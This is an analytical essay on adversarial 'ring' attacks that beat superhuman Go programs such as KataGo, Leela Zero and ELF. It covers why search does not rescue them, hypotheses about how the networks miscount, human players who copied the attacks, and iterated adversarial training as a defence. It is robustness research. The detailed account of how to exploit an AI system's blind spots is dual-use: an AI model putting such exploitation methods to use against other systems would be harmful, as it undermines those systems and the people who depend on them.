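KataGo's value head overrates nearly every position in which the ring is still on the board, so until the search gets close to the capture, it scores every move as an almost certain win. When all moves have the same value, the selection rule divides visits in proportion to the policy head's priors, so the search barely changes the policy head's original ranking of moves.

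The policy head probably makes the problem worse. To find the capture, the search has to follow a series of White moves that fill the ring's liberties. These moves probably have low priors, like the quiet moves in the earlier example, because attacking a group that looks completely safe is normally a waste of time. This part is an inference from how the search works, but it fits a remark by David Wu, KataGo's author, that both heads' predictions in ring positions shifted dramatically once KataGo began training on such positions.

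Go programs already had a similar weakness with the ladder, one of the first tactics beginners learn. One player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it diagonally across the board, until the group reaches the edge or friendly stones. Each side has only one sensible move at a time, but the sequence can last dozens of moves. According to Wang and colleagues, programs sometimes misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids this because Wu wrote a separate ladder-reading routine and gave its results to the network as an input, but that kind of fix is only possible for a weakness someone has already noticed.

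The adversary's training history suggests how it found an attack that works against search. The Go expert looked at games sampled at intervals of about a tenth of the training run, five against each of four versions of KataGo. For each of the adversary's wins, the useful measure is how many moves passed between KataGo's last chance to save its group and the capture.

About 220 million steps into the 545-million-step run, the adversary was beating the 2022 network when it played without search. It usually won by surrounding a large group that had few liberties and leaving many single stones nearby for KataGo to capture, rather than by using rings. KataGo would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and lose both groups on the next move. The adversary won almost no games this way against KataGo with 4,096 visits, because searching one move ahead is enough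 to find the capture.

By 270 million steps, the adversary was mostly attacking rings, yet it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. Its successful attacks on KataGo with 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between KataGo's last chance to escape and the capture, and many of its traps were shorter than that. Toward the end of training, it began to set longer traps and win consistently. Search seems to have let KataGo escape the short traps, so only the longer ones earned the adversary a reward.

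In a discussion of later attacks under the post *Beyond the board*, Wu contrasts rings with another weakness, in which a newer KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. He says search fixes this weakness more easily because the blind spot is only two or three moves deep.

### Returning to the lost positions

A falling win rate does not prove that KataGo judges rings better when it searches more, so Wang and colleagues tested its judgement directly. They took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. The Go expert chose games in which the right and wrong moves were clearly different, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more search in those positions. The opponent in these games was an earlier version of the adversary, trained only against victims with up to 256 visits.

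Some of KataGo's moves were inconclusive. Most of these were strong threats that White must answer but that leave the main fight unresolved. The last column covers a second set of six positions, discussed below.

| KataGo's visits | Ten positions: winning move | Inconclusive | Losing move | Six short traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (as in the game) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
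| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. Some improvement would be likely even without more visits, because the team chose positions where KataGo had gone wrong and its search is partly random, but that would not explain why the results keep improving up to 500,000 visits.

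The team then asked whether the adversary sets deeper traps for opponents that search more. They compared 25 of the earlier adversary's wins against KataGo with shallow search and 25 of the finished adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits. KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 6.36 moves beforehand in the shallow games and 8.36 moves beforehand in the deep ones. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014). The expert also found the positions in the deep games more complex, with more plausible moves.

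Part of the two-move difference may come from selection. A deep search escapes more easily from short traps, so the adversary's wins against it will include more long ones even if the adversary has not changed its approach. This effect could be larger than Wang and colleagues suggest. They say it can't be substantial because the adversary won over three-quarters of its games. But if the traps varied in length as much as they did in the shallow games, roughly following a bell curve, and KataGo escaped from exactly the shortest quarter, the average length of the rest would rise by about 1.2 moves, more than half the observed difference. This is an extreme case, and the training history gives separate evidence that the traps got longer, but the two-move difference is probably an overestimate of how much the adversary adapted.

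Six of the shallow games had a trap of only three moves, whereas none of the deep games had one shorter than five. The team searched these six positions again, and the last column of the table shows the results. KataGo still failed on the last unsolved position at a million visits and solved it only at 2.5 million. Since even a three-move trap can require this much search, the distance to the capture is only part of the difficulty. The network's poor guidance along the way must account for much of the rest.

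For the last test, the team took five random games that the finished adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits. They again found KataGo's last chance to avoid losing in each game, and gave it a billion visits there, about a hundred times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

This is the strongest evidence that more search cannot solve the problem by itself, but it has limits. The positions all come from games in which a million visits had already failed. Five failures out of five are also statistically consistent with a true failure rate of about half. And KataGo might have avoided some of these positions if it had used a billion visits throughout the game.

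### How much protection search gives

Wang and colleagues name three reasons why the adversary's win rate could fall without KataGo judging rings any better.

One is that the adversary's predictions of KataGo's moves become less accurate as KataGo searches more. This clearly matters, since simulating some of KataGo's search corrected mistakes that had made the adversary lose from winning positions when KataGo used a million visits. The expert saw similar mistakes in ten games the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In four of those games, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn. In some of the four, it waited because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend.

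The adversary may also do worse because it has never played against KataGo with this many visits, which may change KataGo's style. Training the adversary against KataGo at ten million visits would show how much this matters, but KataGo would need about 76 times as much search per game as in the last stage of training.

The remaining possibility is that KataGo forms fewer rings when it searches more. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who rarely eats a poisonous mushroom because they hate mushrooms, even if they can't tell which ones are poisonous. Something similar happened partway through training, when a very early KataGo network began winning more often against the adversary, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves and some of them happened to save its group. The evidence from stronger versions points the other way, at least with modest search. In all ten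 lost games with 1,600 visits, the adversary still got its ring or was one stone short of completing it.

In six of those ten games, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture the ring because KataGo broke through the wall or connected to another group. It is unclear whether KataGo had detected the danger, because a player with a large lead might make the same moves just to finish the game safely.

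The position studies avoid all three problems because KataGo chooses again in a fixed position with no opponent. They show that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, but that the improvement depends heavily on the adversary. Half a million visits were enough for most of the traps set by an adversary trained against shallow search, but a billion were not enough for any of the five set by one trained against deeper search.

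The win rates allow a rough estimate of how much search KataGo would need against this attack. KataGo gained about 460 Elo points between 4,096 and ten million visits, or about 41 points for each doubling of its search. If this trend continued, it would win half its games at around 160 million visits per move and 95% at around a trillion. On hardware that needs an hour for ten million visits, those searches would take about 16 hours and 11 years per move. The samples are small, so even the 160 million figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 20 million to 7 billion. The trend may also change outside the tested range.

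Searching more therefore helps protect KataGo, though it takes a lot of compute. It makes an existing adversary less reliable, but an attacker with the resources for further training can respond with deeper traps.

### What goes wrong in the network

The search fails because the network misjudges rings. Wu proposed an explanation for this in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in most layers each point on the board combines information only from itself and adjacent points. To judge a large group, the network has to pass information from neighbour to neighbour through dozens of layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

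A simple way to count a group's liberties under this restriction is to keep running totals. At each stone, the network adds that stone's liberties to the total arriving from one side and passes the sum to the other side, then does the same in the opposite direction. The totals stop at the ends of an open chain, so the count is correct, but on a ring they keep circulating and count the same liberties again.

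A simplified example is a ring of 24 stones with 6 liberties. After 48 layers, the total travelling in each direction has gone round the ring twice and reached 12, so the two directions together give 24 liberties instead of 6. A group with 24 liberties would hardly ever lose a race to capture. To avoid the error, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

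Training rarely requires it to learn this. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of normal games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. In professional Go, a notable case comes up only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are extremely common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them. A counting method that fails only on large rings would therefore be right in more than 99.9% of normal games.

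The post expresses doubt that this explanation is complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, since KataGo fails only when there is a large ring. In his tests, the error disappeared when he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, and it made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside. He was more than 70% confident that his explanation is broadly right.

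Wu later suggested that miscounted eyes, the separate empty points that keep a group alive, may matter more than miscounted liberties. Commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the open-source program Leela Zero, he said that his experiments pointed to the same counting error with eyes. This error would also explain KataGo's confidence better, because a group with many liberties can still die if the groups around it are stronger, while a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive whatever surrounds it. A network that counts one eye twice would evaluate the ring as impossible to kill.

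The role of convolution is now in doubt, because Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to play Go, and it also lost to ring attacks. They suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. Wu also emphasizes missing data in the comments on *Beyond the board*. Fights involving rings vary in many ways, including the size of the ring, the number of liberties on each side and whether the bait is alive. Self-play covers ordinary fights fairly well but rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not seem to carry over to fights involving rings.

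Ju, Wu and colleagues provide evidence on both points in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). They trained two ten-block Go networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other included three transformer blocks, which can relate any two points on the board directly. They tested how well each network predicted who would end up owning the stones in 24 ring positions from the KataGo games. Ownership runs from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so always predicting 0 (undecided) would give a mean squared error of about 1. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, so its predictions were usually confident and wrong. The mixed network's error was 1.07.

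The mixed network also did much better in play. Ju and colleagues had both networks continue from these positions against the ring adversary, 30 times each. The convolutional network lost its ring 70.4% of the time and the mixed network 23.9%. The design of the network therefore affects how badly it misjudges rings, but the mixed network has not really learned to judge them, because an error of 1.07 is no better than answering "undecided" every time.

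The convolutional network made the same kind of error as KataGo although it had learned only from human games, so self-play can't be the whole cause. A shortage of rings in the training data would explain both errors, since rings are rare in human games too.

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a complete ring. They made each change by recolouring one or two stones or moving a stone by one space, and checked that it left the best move and the status of every group the same. Any large difference in the network's internal activity should then come from the ring.

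Each layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, which are board-sized maps of numbers. Up to layer 25, the paired positions produced fairly similar activity. In layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly between the two positions across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the team compared the 2022 network with a later version that had trained on ring positions. The difference between paired positions was fainter when the ring was safe either way. It vanished in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the changed stone had no effect.

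These channels clearly respond to rings, but the error may not start there. The later version of KataGo gradually diverged from the 2022 network after about layer 11, with pronounced differences around layer 16 and especially around layers 21 and 22. A running count along the ring also would not directly produce a change across the whole board. Some steps in KataGo's network combine information from the whole board, so layer 26 may only be spreading a result that earlier layers computed.

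To show that a channel causes the error, researchers would have to change its activity and see whether KataGo's judgement changes too. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* did this kind of causal analysis for ladders in Leela Zero, and found one channel near the start of the network that was overwhelmingly important for recognising stones that would break a ladder. Wang and colleagues compared activity in ring positions but did not change it, so Wu's account of double counting is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it inside the network.

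## Whether the attack carries over to other Go programs, including AlphaGo

KataGo's weakness to rings could be specific to its training, in which case it would be little evidence about AlphaGo. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran their finished ring adversary against two programs it had not encountered in training, and the team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, tried the same strategy by hand.

### The unchanged adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

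Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are open-source programs that follow DeepMind's published methods. Wang and colleagues used the final network of each, with up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against the 2022 KataGo network with 128 visits, which is about as strong as the best human player.

The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF, so the difference between the two programs could easily be due to chance.

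These rates are still surprisingly high for an adversary that lost to a novice by 36.5 and 65.5 points. By the rating estimates given earlier, the top-ranked human would win only about 4% of games against ELF.

The rates are still far below the 97% the adversary scored against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The extra search explains little of the drop, because the adversary won 82% of its games against KataGo with a million visits. The change of program matters more, because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves, while Leela Zero and ELF often played different ones. Building and surrounding a ring takes more than a hundred moves, so a wrong prediction could spoil the plan at many points.

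How well an attack works can depend on which version of a program it was trained against. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against the 2022 KataGo network and another against an older version. Each did better against the version it had trained on, regardless of how much search the victim used.

David Wu, KataGo's author, avoided the prediction problem by testing other programs without the adversary. He put ring positions directly into Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo (another independent copy of AlphaZero), and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. Wu says some programs may play in ways that make a ring harder to build. But he thinks the adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF are probably due more to its not having been trained against them, and he expects that an adversary trained against either would win consistently.

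### People who learned the attack

A person can adjust when a program makes an unexpected move. Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. He followed the adversary's plan, getting the program to build a ring around a small inner group, and made sure he had enough points elsewhere for capturing the ring to decide the game.

| Program | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
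|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a customised KataGo on the KGS server | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Starting with 3, 5 or 9 extra stones | Won every game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won |
| KataGo, with a newer network than the 2022 one | 100,000 visits | Won |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot on KGS at the time, and its operators had no connection to the research team. According to *Human games*, Pelrine captured the ring even in the one game he lost to it, but the bot still had enough points to win. Wang and colleagues give no win rate at 100,000 visits, so those games show that the plan can work against deep search but not how reliably it does.

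In the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to close the ring. KataGo's mistake came later, when it failed to rescue the ring, and it resigned at move 210. Leela Zero with 100,000 visits could still have escaped at move 156 by capturing one of the groups surrounding its ring, but it didn't, and it resigned at move 199.

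The handicap games were more extreme. A professional who started with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. JBXKata005 had that advantage against Pelrine, and its extra stones surrounded his inner group from the start. His own wall was full of holes when he completed it at move 141. The bot could easily have made its ring safe or captured key stones in the wall, but it did neither.

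Wang and colleagues list wins that other people have since achieved with the attack against ELF, Leela Zero, the open-source program Sai, and Tencent's FineArt. *Vision transformer*, a page on the research project's website, adds the Chinese program Golaxy. At first, the only evidence for Golaxy was a video in which it misjudged prepared ring positions, which is weaker evidence than a win from an empty board. FineArt and Golaxy are especially relevant to AlphaGo because outsiders cannot download the networks of any of the three. Someone who learned the attack on an open program could apparently use it on a closed one.

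Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo in July 2026 shows how different the attack is from winning by playing well. Shin received a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points, and won the third by 11.5 points in 221 moves (강, 2026, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*). Pelrine, an amateur, had used the attack to beat a KataGo bot while giving it nine stones. The two opponents were different versions of KataGo with different settings, but that could hardly explain a gap of eleven stones.

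The time limits also favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), Shin had five hours plus 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four consumer graphics cards and could not calculate during Shin's turns. KataGo was probably still well above human strength, since 20 seconds allow about 55,000 visits if ten million take an hour.

In the second game, Shin played the Flying Dagger, an opening so complicated that Wang and colleagues list it among the known difficulties of Go programs. Wu had already dealt with this in KataGo by adding many of the opening's variations to the training, so Shin's choice probably wasn't an exploit. According to 羊城晚报, he chose it because the long opening sequence fills much of the board and leaves KataGo less room to catch up.

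Pelrine defeated KataGo in even games about three years before Shin did, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat it. Shin won two games out of three by ordinary strong play, with a handicap that most professionals would probably have found too small.

### From these programs to AlphaGo

Nobody has run the attack on AlphaGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, published by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, stresses that KataGo is even stronger than AlphaGo. KataGo's greater strength does not by itself mean AlphaGo is vulnerable, because a weaker program can be harder to beat with a particular trick. The finished adversary beat the 2022 KataGo network but did poorly against a very early and much weaker one. The case that AlphaGo is vulnerable depends instead on how closely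 it resembles the programs that lost.

AlphaGo resembles KataGo most closely in its search, which is nearly the same and would not correct an evaluation that is wrong in every position containing a ring. AlphaGo searched on powerful hardware in its matches, and Wang and colleagues know of no published figure for how many visits it used. But KataGo lost most of its games against the attack even with ten million visits, so AlphaGo would have needed an enormous search to be protected by search alone.

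AlphaGo's networks were also convolutional, like those of every program that people have beaten with ring attacks. The attack may not depend on convolutional networks, though, since *Vision transformer* reports that a Go program with a different kind of network is vulnerable too.

The training differed more, because AlphaGo started from human games. Fights over large rings are very rare in those games, so they probably gave AlphaGo little protection. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained only on human games made the same kind of error as KataGo.

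These similarities make it likely that AlphaGo misjudged large rings. It is less certain that an opponent could have exploited this weakness, because AlphaGo would also have had to build a ring and leave it undefended. Three differences between the programs could have made the weakness harder to exploit.

The 2016 AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging its value network's estimate with the result of playing the position out to the end using a fast, simple policy. If the network gave AlphaGo a 99% chance of winning, but AlphaGo lost the ring, and with it the game, in half of these playouts, the combined estimate would be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 75%. The search would then start to favor other moves long before the value network's own estimate fell. KataGo doesn't use such playouts. It is unknown whether rings would have been captured that often in AlphaGo's playouts, because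 the simple policy might also have failed to play the necessary moves.

The 2016 networks were also shallow, with about 13 layers, compared with dozens in KataGo. If Wu's explanation is right, the running total that causes the overcounting couldn't travel all the way around a ring of 24 stones in 13 layers, so AlphaGo might have made a different mistake, or a smaller one. But Ju and colleagues' network was also much shallower than KataGo's and still failed, so a shallow network may not be much protection. The AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie in 2017 was more like KataGo because its network was much deeper, although it still used playouts.

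AlphaGo's style is the hardest difference to assess. As 羊城晚报 explains, AlphaGo tried only to maximise its chance of winning and played safely once ahead, whereas KataGo also tries to win by more points. The ring attack gives its victim a huge lead early on. A cautious program might then make defensive moves that happen to save the ring, as the very early KataGo network did. But AlphaGo was known for slack moves when it was far ahead, and a program that wastes moves gives its opponent time to finish the wall.

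Leela Zero is probably the best guide to how the attack would fare against AlphaGo, because it is also related to AlphaGo and the adversary had never trained against it. The unchanged adversary would probably win only a small share of games against AlphaGo, while a skilled person who could practise against AlphaGo might win many. An adversary trained against AlphaGo would have the best chance, judging by Timbers and colleagues' adversary, which trained against AlphaZero and won most of its games even when AlphaZero searched.

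### What DeepMind knew about AlphaGo's blind spots

AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol, in the fourth game of their 2016 match, shows that its search could miss a serious misjudgement. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing Lee's 78th move at 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, who led the company, tweeted that AlphaGo then made a mistake on move 79, as WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reported. In further tweets, reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*, he said that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87.

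The low probability may explain why AlphaGo did not anticipate move 78. In the earlier two-move illustration, if the quiet move's prior were lowered from 0.01 to 0.0001, the search would first try it after about 660,000 visits instead of about 200. But the low probability cannot explain the mistake on move 79, because Lee had already played move 78 and AlphaGo could search the resulting position directly. The value network still overestimated AlphaGo's chances, and neither the search nor the playouts corrected the error in time.

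This resembles KataGo's failure in ring positions, where the estimate also stays high until shortly before the capture. But Lee found one brilliant move in one position, not a plan he could repeat in every game, and he lost the fifth game.

AlphaGo had the same problem in other games. An interview about the program in Communications of the ACM refers to its "delusions", meaning persistent holes in its evaluation. Hsu (2020), summarising an interview with AlphaGo's lead researcher David Silver, writes that such holes showed up in about one game in five, and that Silver had predicted AlphaGo might lose one game to Lee this way. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a five-game match is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. AlphaGo ran into these holes without facing an opponent trained to find them, so such an opponent would presumably have found more.

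DeepMind tried to repair them. A forum post, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (2016), reports that Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, said in a talk that the program now found the right reply when shown the position from the fourth game. That is a narrow test, because a retrained program can handle a known position and still fail in related ones, as the retrained robots did against new adversaries.

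Hassabis was more cautious before the 2017 match against Ke Jie. According to The Verge, he was confident that AlphaGo had improved in such positions but added that "we don't know for sure until we play against an amazing master". AlphaGo then won all three games. A match against a top professional tests ordinary strength well but is a poor way to find rare weaknesses. Nobody exploited KataGo's weakness with rings until researchers trained an adversary.

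According to Hsu, DeepMind developed AlphaZero partly to eliminate these holes. AlphaZero may well have eliminated many of those that came up in normal play, but Timbers and colleagues later showed that a trained opponent could still find weaknesses in it.

### Ke Jie's claim

In August 2026, Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs on a full-size board by playing like a fool. 网易's *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！靠的不是硬实力是强行扮弱智 装傻欺骗AI* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news site, quotes him as saying that players had found a bug in the programs and were not winning by strength, and that the programs always ended up having stones stolen from them.

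Ke's evidence came from two other players. He said that Shibano Ryunosuke, a Japanese professional and programmer, could give a program nine stones and still win, and that the Chinese professional Jiang Weijie had once shown Ke a crushing win against a top-level program. The post's own summary says only that Shibano beat older versions of FineArt and KataGo, and it describes him as receiving the nine stones, which reverses what Ke said. Ke's version is believable, since Pelrine had already won while giving nine stones.

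*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post by another user, 三言财经, reports Ke as saying that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug when they played. He had once called AlphaGo flawless and doubted that he could beat it even with three extra stones. According to the post, Ke also said that people first used a very weak program to beat strong ones, and then discovered that humans could copy it. That sounds like the research on KataGo, so his remarks probably don't describe an independent discovery.

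Ke is a credible witness to what he has seen, and a top professional who had practiced the attack might carry it out better than Pelrine did. But neither post includes a game record or the search settings for Jiang's win, or describes a test on AlphaGo. Ke's confidence about AlphaGo rests on the same inference from later programs. He played it only three times in the 2017 match, and he says he was trying to win by playing strong Go.

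## Whether defended Go programs with search can still be beaten

The programs in the previous section had not trained on rings before the attacks. KataGo has trained on them since December 2022. Researchers have repeatedly trained new adversaries against its improved networks and have also tried two defences of their own.

### KataGo's own defence

David Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which a ring attack was under way. According to Wang and colleagues, he spent hours hand-picking these positions from the adversary's games. He also added contrasting versions, such as the same group with a different number of liberties. KataGo played both sides to the end, so its network learned from how these fights turned out. Wu later added ring positions that Go players had found online, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

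The original adversary soon began losing nearly all its games. It had won all 50 test games against the last network from before the change, with the network using 200 visits. Against a network from May 2023, it won 118 of 2,000 games when the network played without search and none of 400 when the network used 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the improved networks for another 1,155 V100 days, about half as much as its original training. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 33%) with 100,000 visits. The adversary still attacked rings, but they were now in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. Its win rate against the undefended 2022 network with 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 56%, so it had adapted to the new victim rather than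 simply become a better attacker.

Wang and colleagues stopped training the adversary because of a conference deadline, while it was still improving. But each gain took more computing than it had against the undefended network. They thought it plausible that much more defensive training could make KataGo take too much computing to exploit.

### Attacks on later KataGo networks

Tseng and colleagues tested that possibility on networks from December 2023 and May 2024. They estimate that, since the defence began, these had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training as the May 2023 network.

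Hoping to find a new attack, they trained one of their adversaries from an early version of the original one, saved before it had discovered rings. It learned what they call the gift attack. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones, without gaining anything in return. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with superko rules and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid. The gift would not help KataGo even without those rules.

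The gift adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network when the network used 512 visits. The adversary's training used 6% as much computing as the network's. Its win rate dropped sharply when KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. The Go expert Kellin Pelrine could copy the attack when KataGo played without search, but he failed repeatedly when it used 256 and 512 visits.

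Pelrine's experience suggests why search is such a good defence here. KataGo has to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but searching a few moves further in that part of the board reveals that the move is disastrous. The attacker therefore has to balance the appeal of moves all over the board, which gets harder as KataGo searches more. In a ring attack, by contrast, the capture can be many moves away, and the attacker mainly needs to keep KataGo's search away from one area.

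Ring attacks also still worked. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 1,098 V100 days against newer KataGo networks as they came out. This "continuous" adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits and 27% with 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary had varied its shapes. The team suspects that KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that worked. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win by copying this attack at 512 visits. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to examine the danger.

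In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

Another adversary then beat the May 2024 network using a larger, elongated ring. This adversary won 75% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 56% with 65,536, although it had trained only against victims with up to 1,024 visits. Its training started from the adversary that beat the May 2023 network and took 293 more V100 GPU-days. That is less than 1% of the computing used to train its victim, or 9% counting all the earlier training it built on. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped because games against victims with more search were starting to need too much computing.

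The big-ring adversary also did better than the continuous one against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, so the results above do not mean that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous adversary had probably settled by chance on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. Pelrine also found the big ring much easier to copy, and beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

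KataGo's defence reliably stopped the attacks whose positions it had trained on, but it did not generalise to rings of a different shape or size. These variations hardly matter to a person, who can use the same defence against all of them.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence depended on people finding new attacks and choosing positions by hand. Tseng and colleagues automated both steps with a method they call iterated adversarial training. They started with the undefended 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary. In each round, they trained the victim to beat the latest adversary, then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it. They repeated this nine times.

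During the defence step, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The team chose a far larger share than KataGo's few tenths of a percent because it was willing to give up some ordinary playing strength. The final victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, but still clearly superhuman in normal games.

Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 V100 days, far less than the 5,114 needed to train the adversary. In each round, the victim quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the latest adversary when it used 256 visits. It also beat the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, and it still lost many games when it searched very little.

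Each new adversary found another form of the ring attack. The first made a small living group inside the ring, and the second made a very large one. In rounds four to six, the adversary claimed an area and then let the victim invade it. The victim's stones cut off part of the adversary's group and closed a ring around it. Later versions used ko fights inside the ring, and the last favoured a small diamond shape.

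The final adversary, after training against victims using at most 512 visits, won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It won by attacking rings, but a strong player could match its win rate by ordinary means, since the 2022 network won 66% against the same victim when both used 4,096 visits. There was no tenth round, so the victim never trained against this adversary. The victim would presumably have learned to beat it, as it did the earlier ones, but nothing in the first nine rounds suggests that another new adversary would have failed.

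The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their victims even at 16 visits, but the final adversary later beat those same victims, including at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training and that the victims were no safer. A defence can easily appear to work because the attack used to test it was poor.

### Fresh attacks on the final victim

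An outside attacker would not have the victims from each round to practise on, so the team imitated one by training two new adversaries directly against the final victim.

One of the adversaries is called the atari adversary, after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. It started from the same early version as the gift adversary but still ended up attacking rings. Part of the victim's ring consists of bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of one space. This is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to cut a joint. The victim makes the usual connecting move, but this fills its own last spare liberty, and it loses the entire ring on the next move. It could have saved the ring by capturing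 one of the many stones that the adversary had left in atari.

The other, the stalling adversary, passes for its first few moves and then attacks a ring. It started from the finished original adversary.

| Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Computing, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 81% | 4% | 5% |
| Stalling | 91% | 5% | 9% |

Both adversaries are effective against a victim that already plays at a superhuman level, but neither works well when the victim searches more deeply. At 4,096 visits, the original ring adversary won 94% of games against the undefended KataGo after about 1,200 V100 days of training, while the atari adversary won 4% against the defended program after about 1,400. The comparison is not exact, because each figure comes from a single training run and the atari adversary never trained against more than 512 visits. But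 it is good evidence that nine rounds of defence made the program harder for a new attacker to beat when the program also had plenty of search.

This result does not show that new attackers would keep failing. Both adversaries had stopped improving, but the original adversary also made little progress against search for hundreds of V100 days before it suddenly found longer traps. Tseng and colleagues say they cannot predict whether more training would produce a similar jump. The final adversary from the nine rounds proves that the victim still has weaknesses when it searches deeply, and a new attacker might find them.

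That adversary also won 66% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network with 256 visits and 36% with 4,096, though it had never trained against that network. The two programs had learned to defend against rings separately, one from selected positions and the other from full games, yet they shared some remaining weaknesses.

### How training and search combine

A defence could help by lowering the adversary's win rate at a given amount of search, or by making each increase in search more useful. Converting the win rates to Elo differences allows a rough comparison of the two effects. The table shows how many Elo points the adversary's advantage shrinks, on average, each time the victim's search doubles.

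| Victim | Adversary | Visits compared | Victim's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo, undefended | Original ring | 4,096 and 10 million | 41 |
| May 2023 KataGo | Retrained ring | 4,096 and 100,000 | 54 |
| December 2023 KataGo | Continuous | 4,096 and 65,536 | 70 |
| May 2024 KataGo | Big ring | 4,096 and 65,536 | 37 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Final adversary of the nine rounds | 4,096 and 65,536 | 30 |
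| Victim after nine rounds | Atari | 512 and 4,096 | 268 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Stalling | 512 and 4,096 | 304 |

For comparison, doubling its search gained the 2022 KataGo network about 150 points against a copy of itself with fixed search. KataGo's training website similarly estimates a gain of 150 to 250 points in ordinary games for each doubling of speed. Extra search is therefore much less useful against the strongest ring attacks than in normal play. Tseng and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their full curves and count it as a lack of inference-compute robustness. By the same test, the defended programs are fairly robust to the gift and atari attacks.

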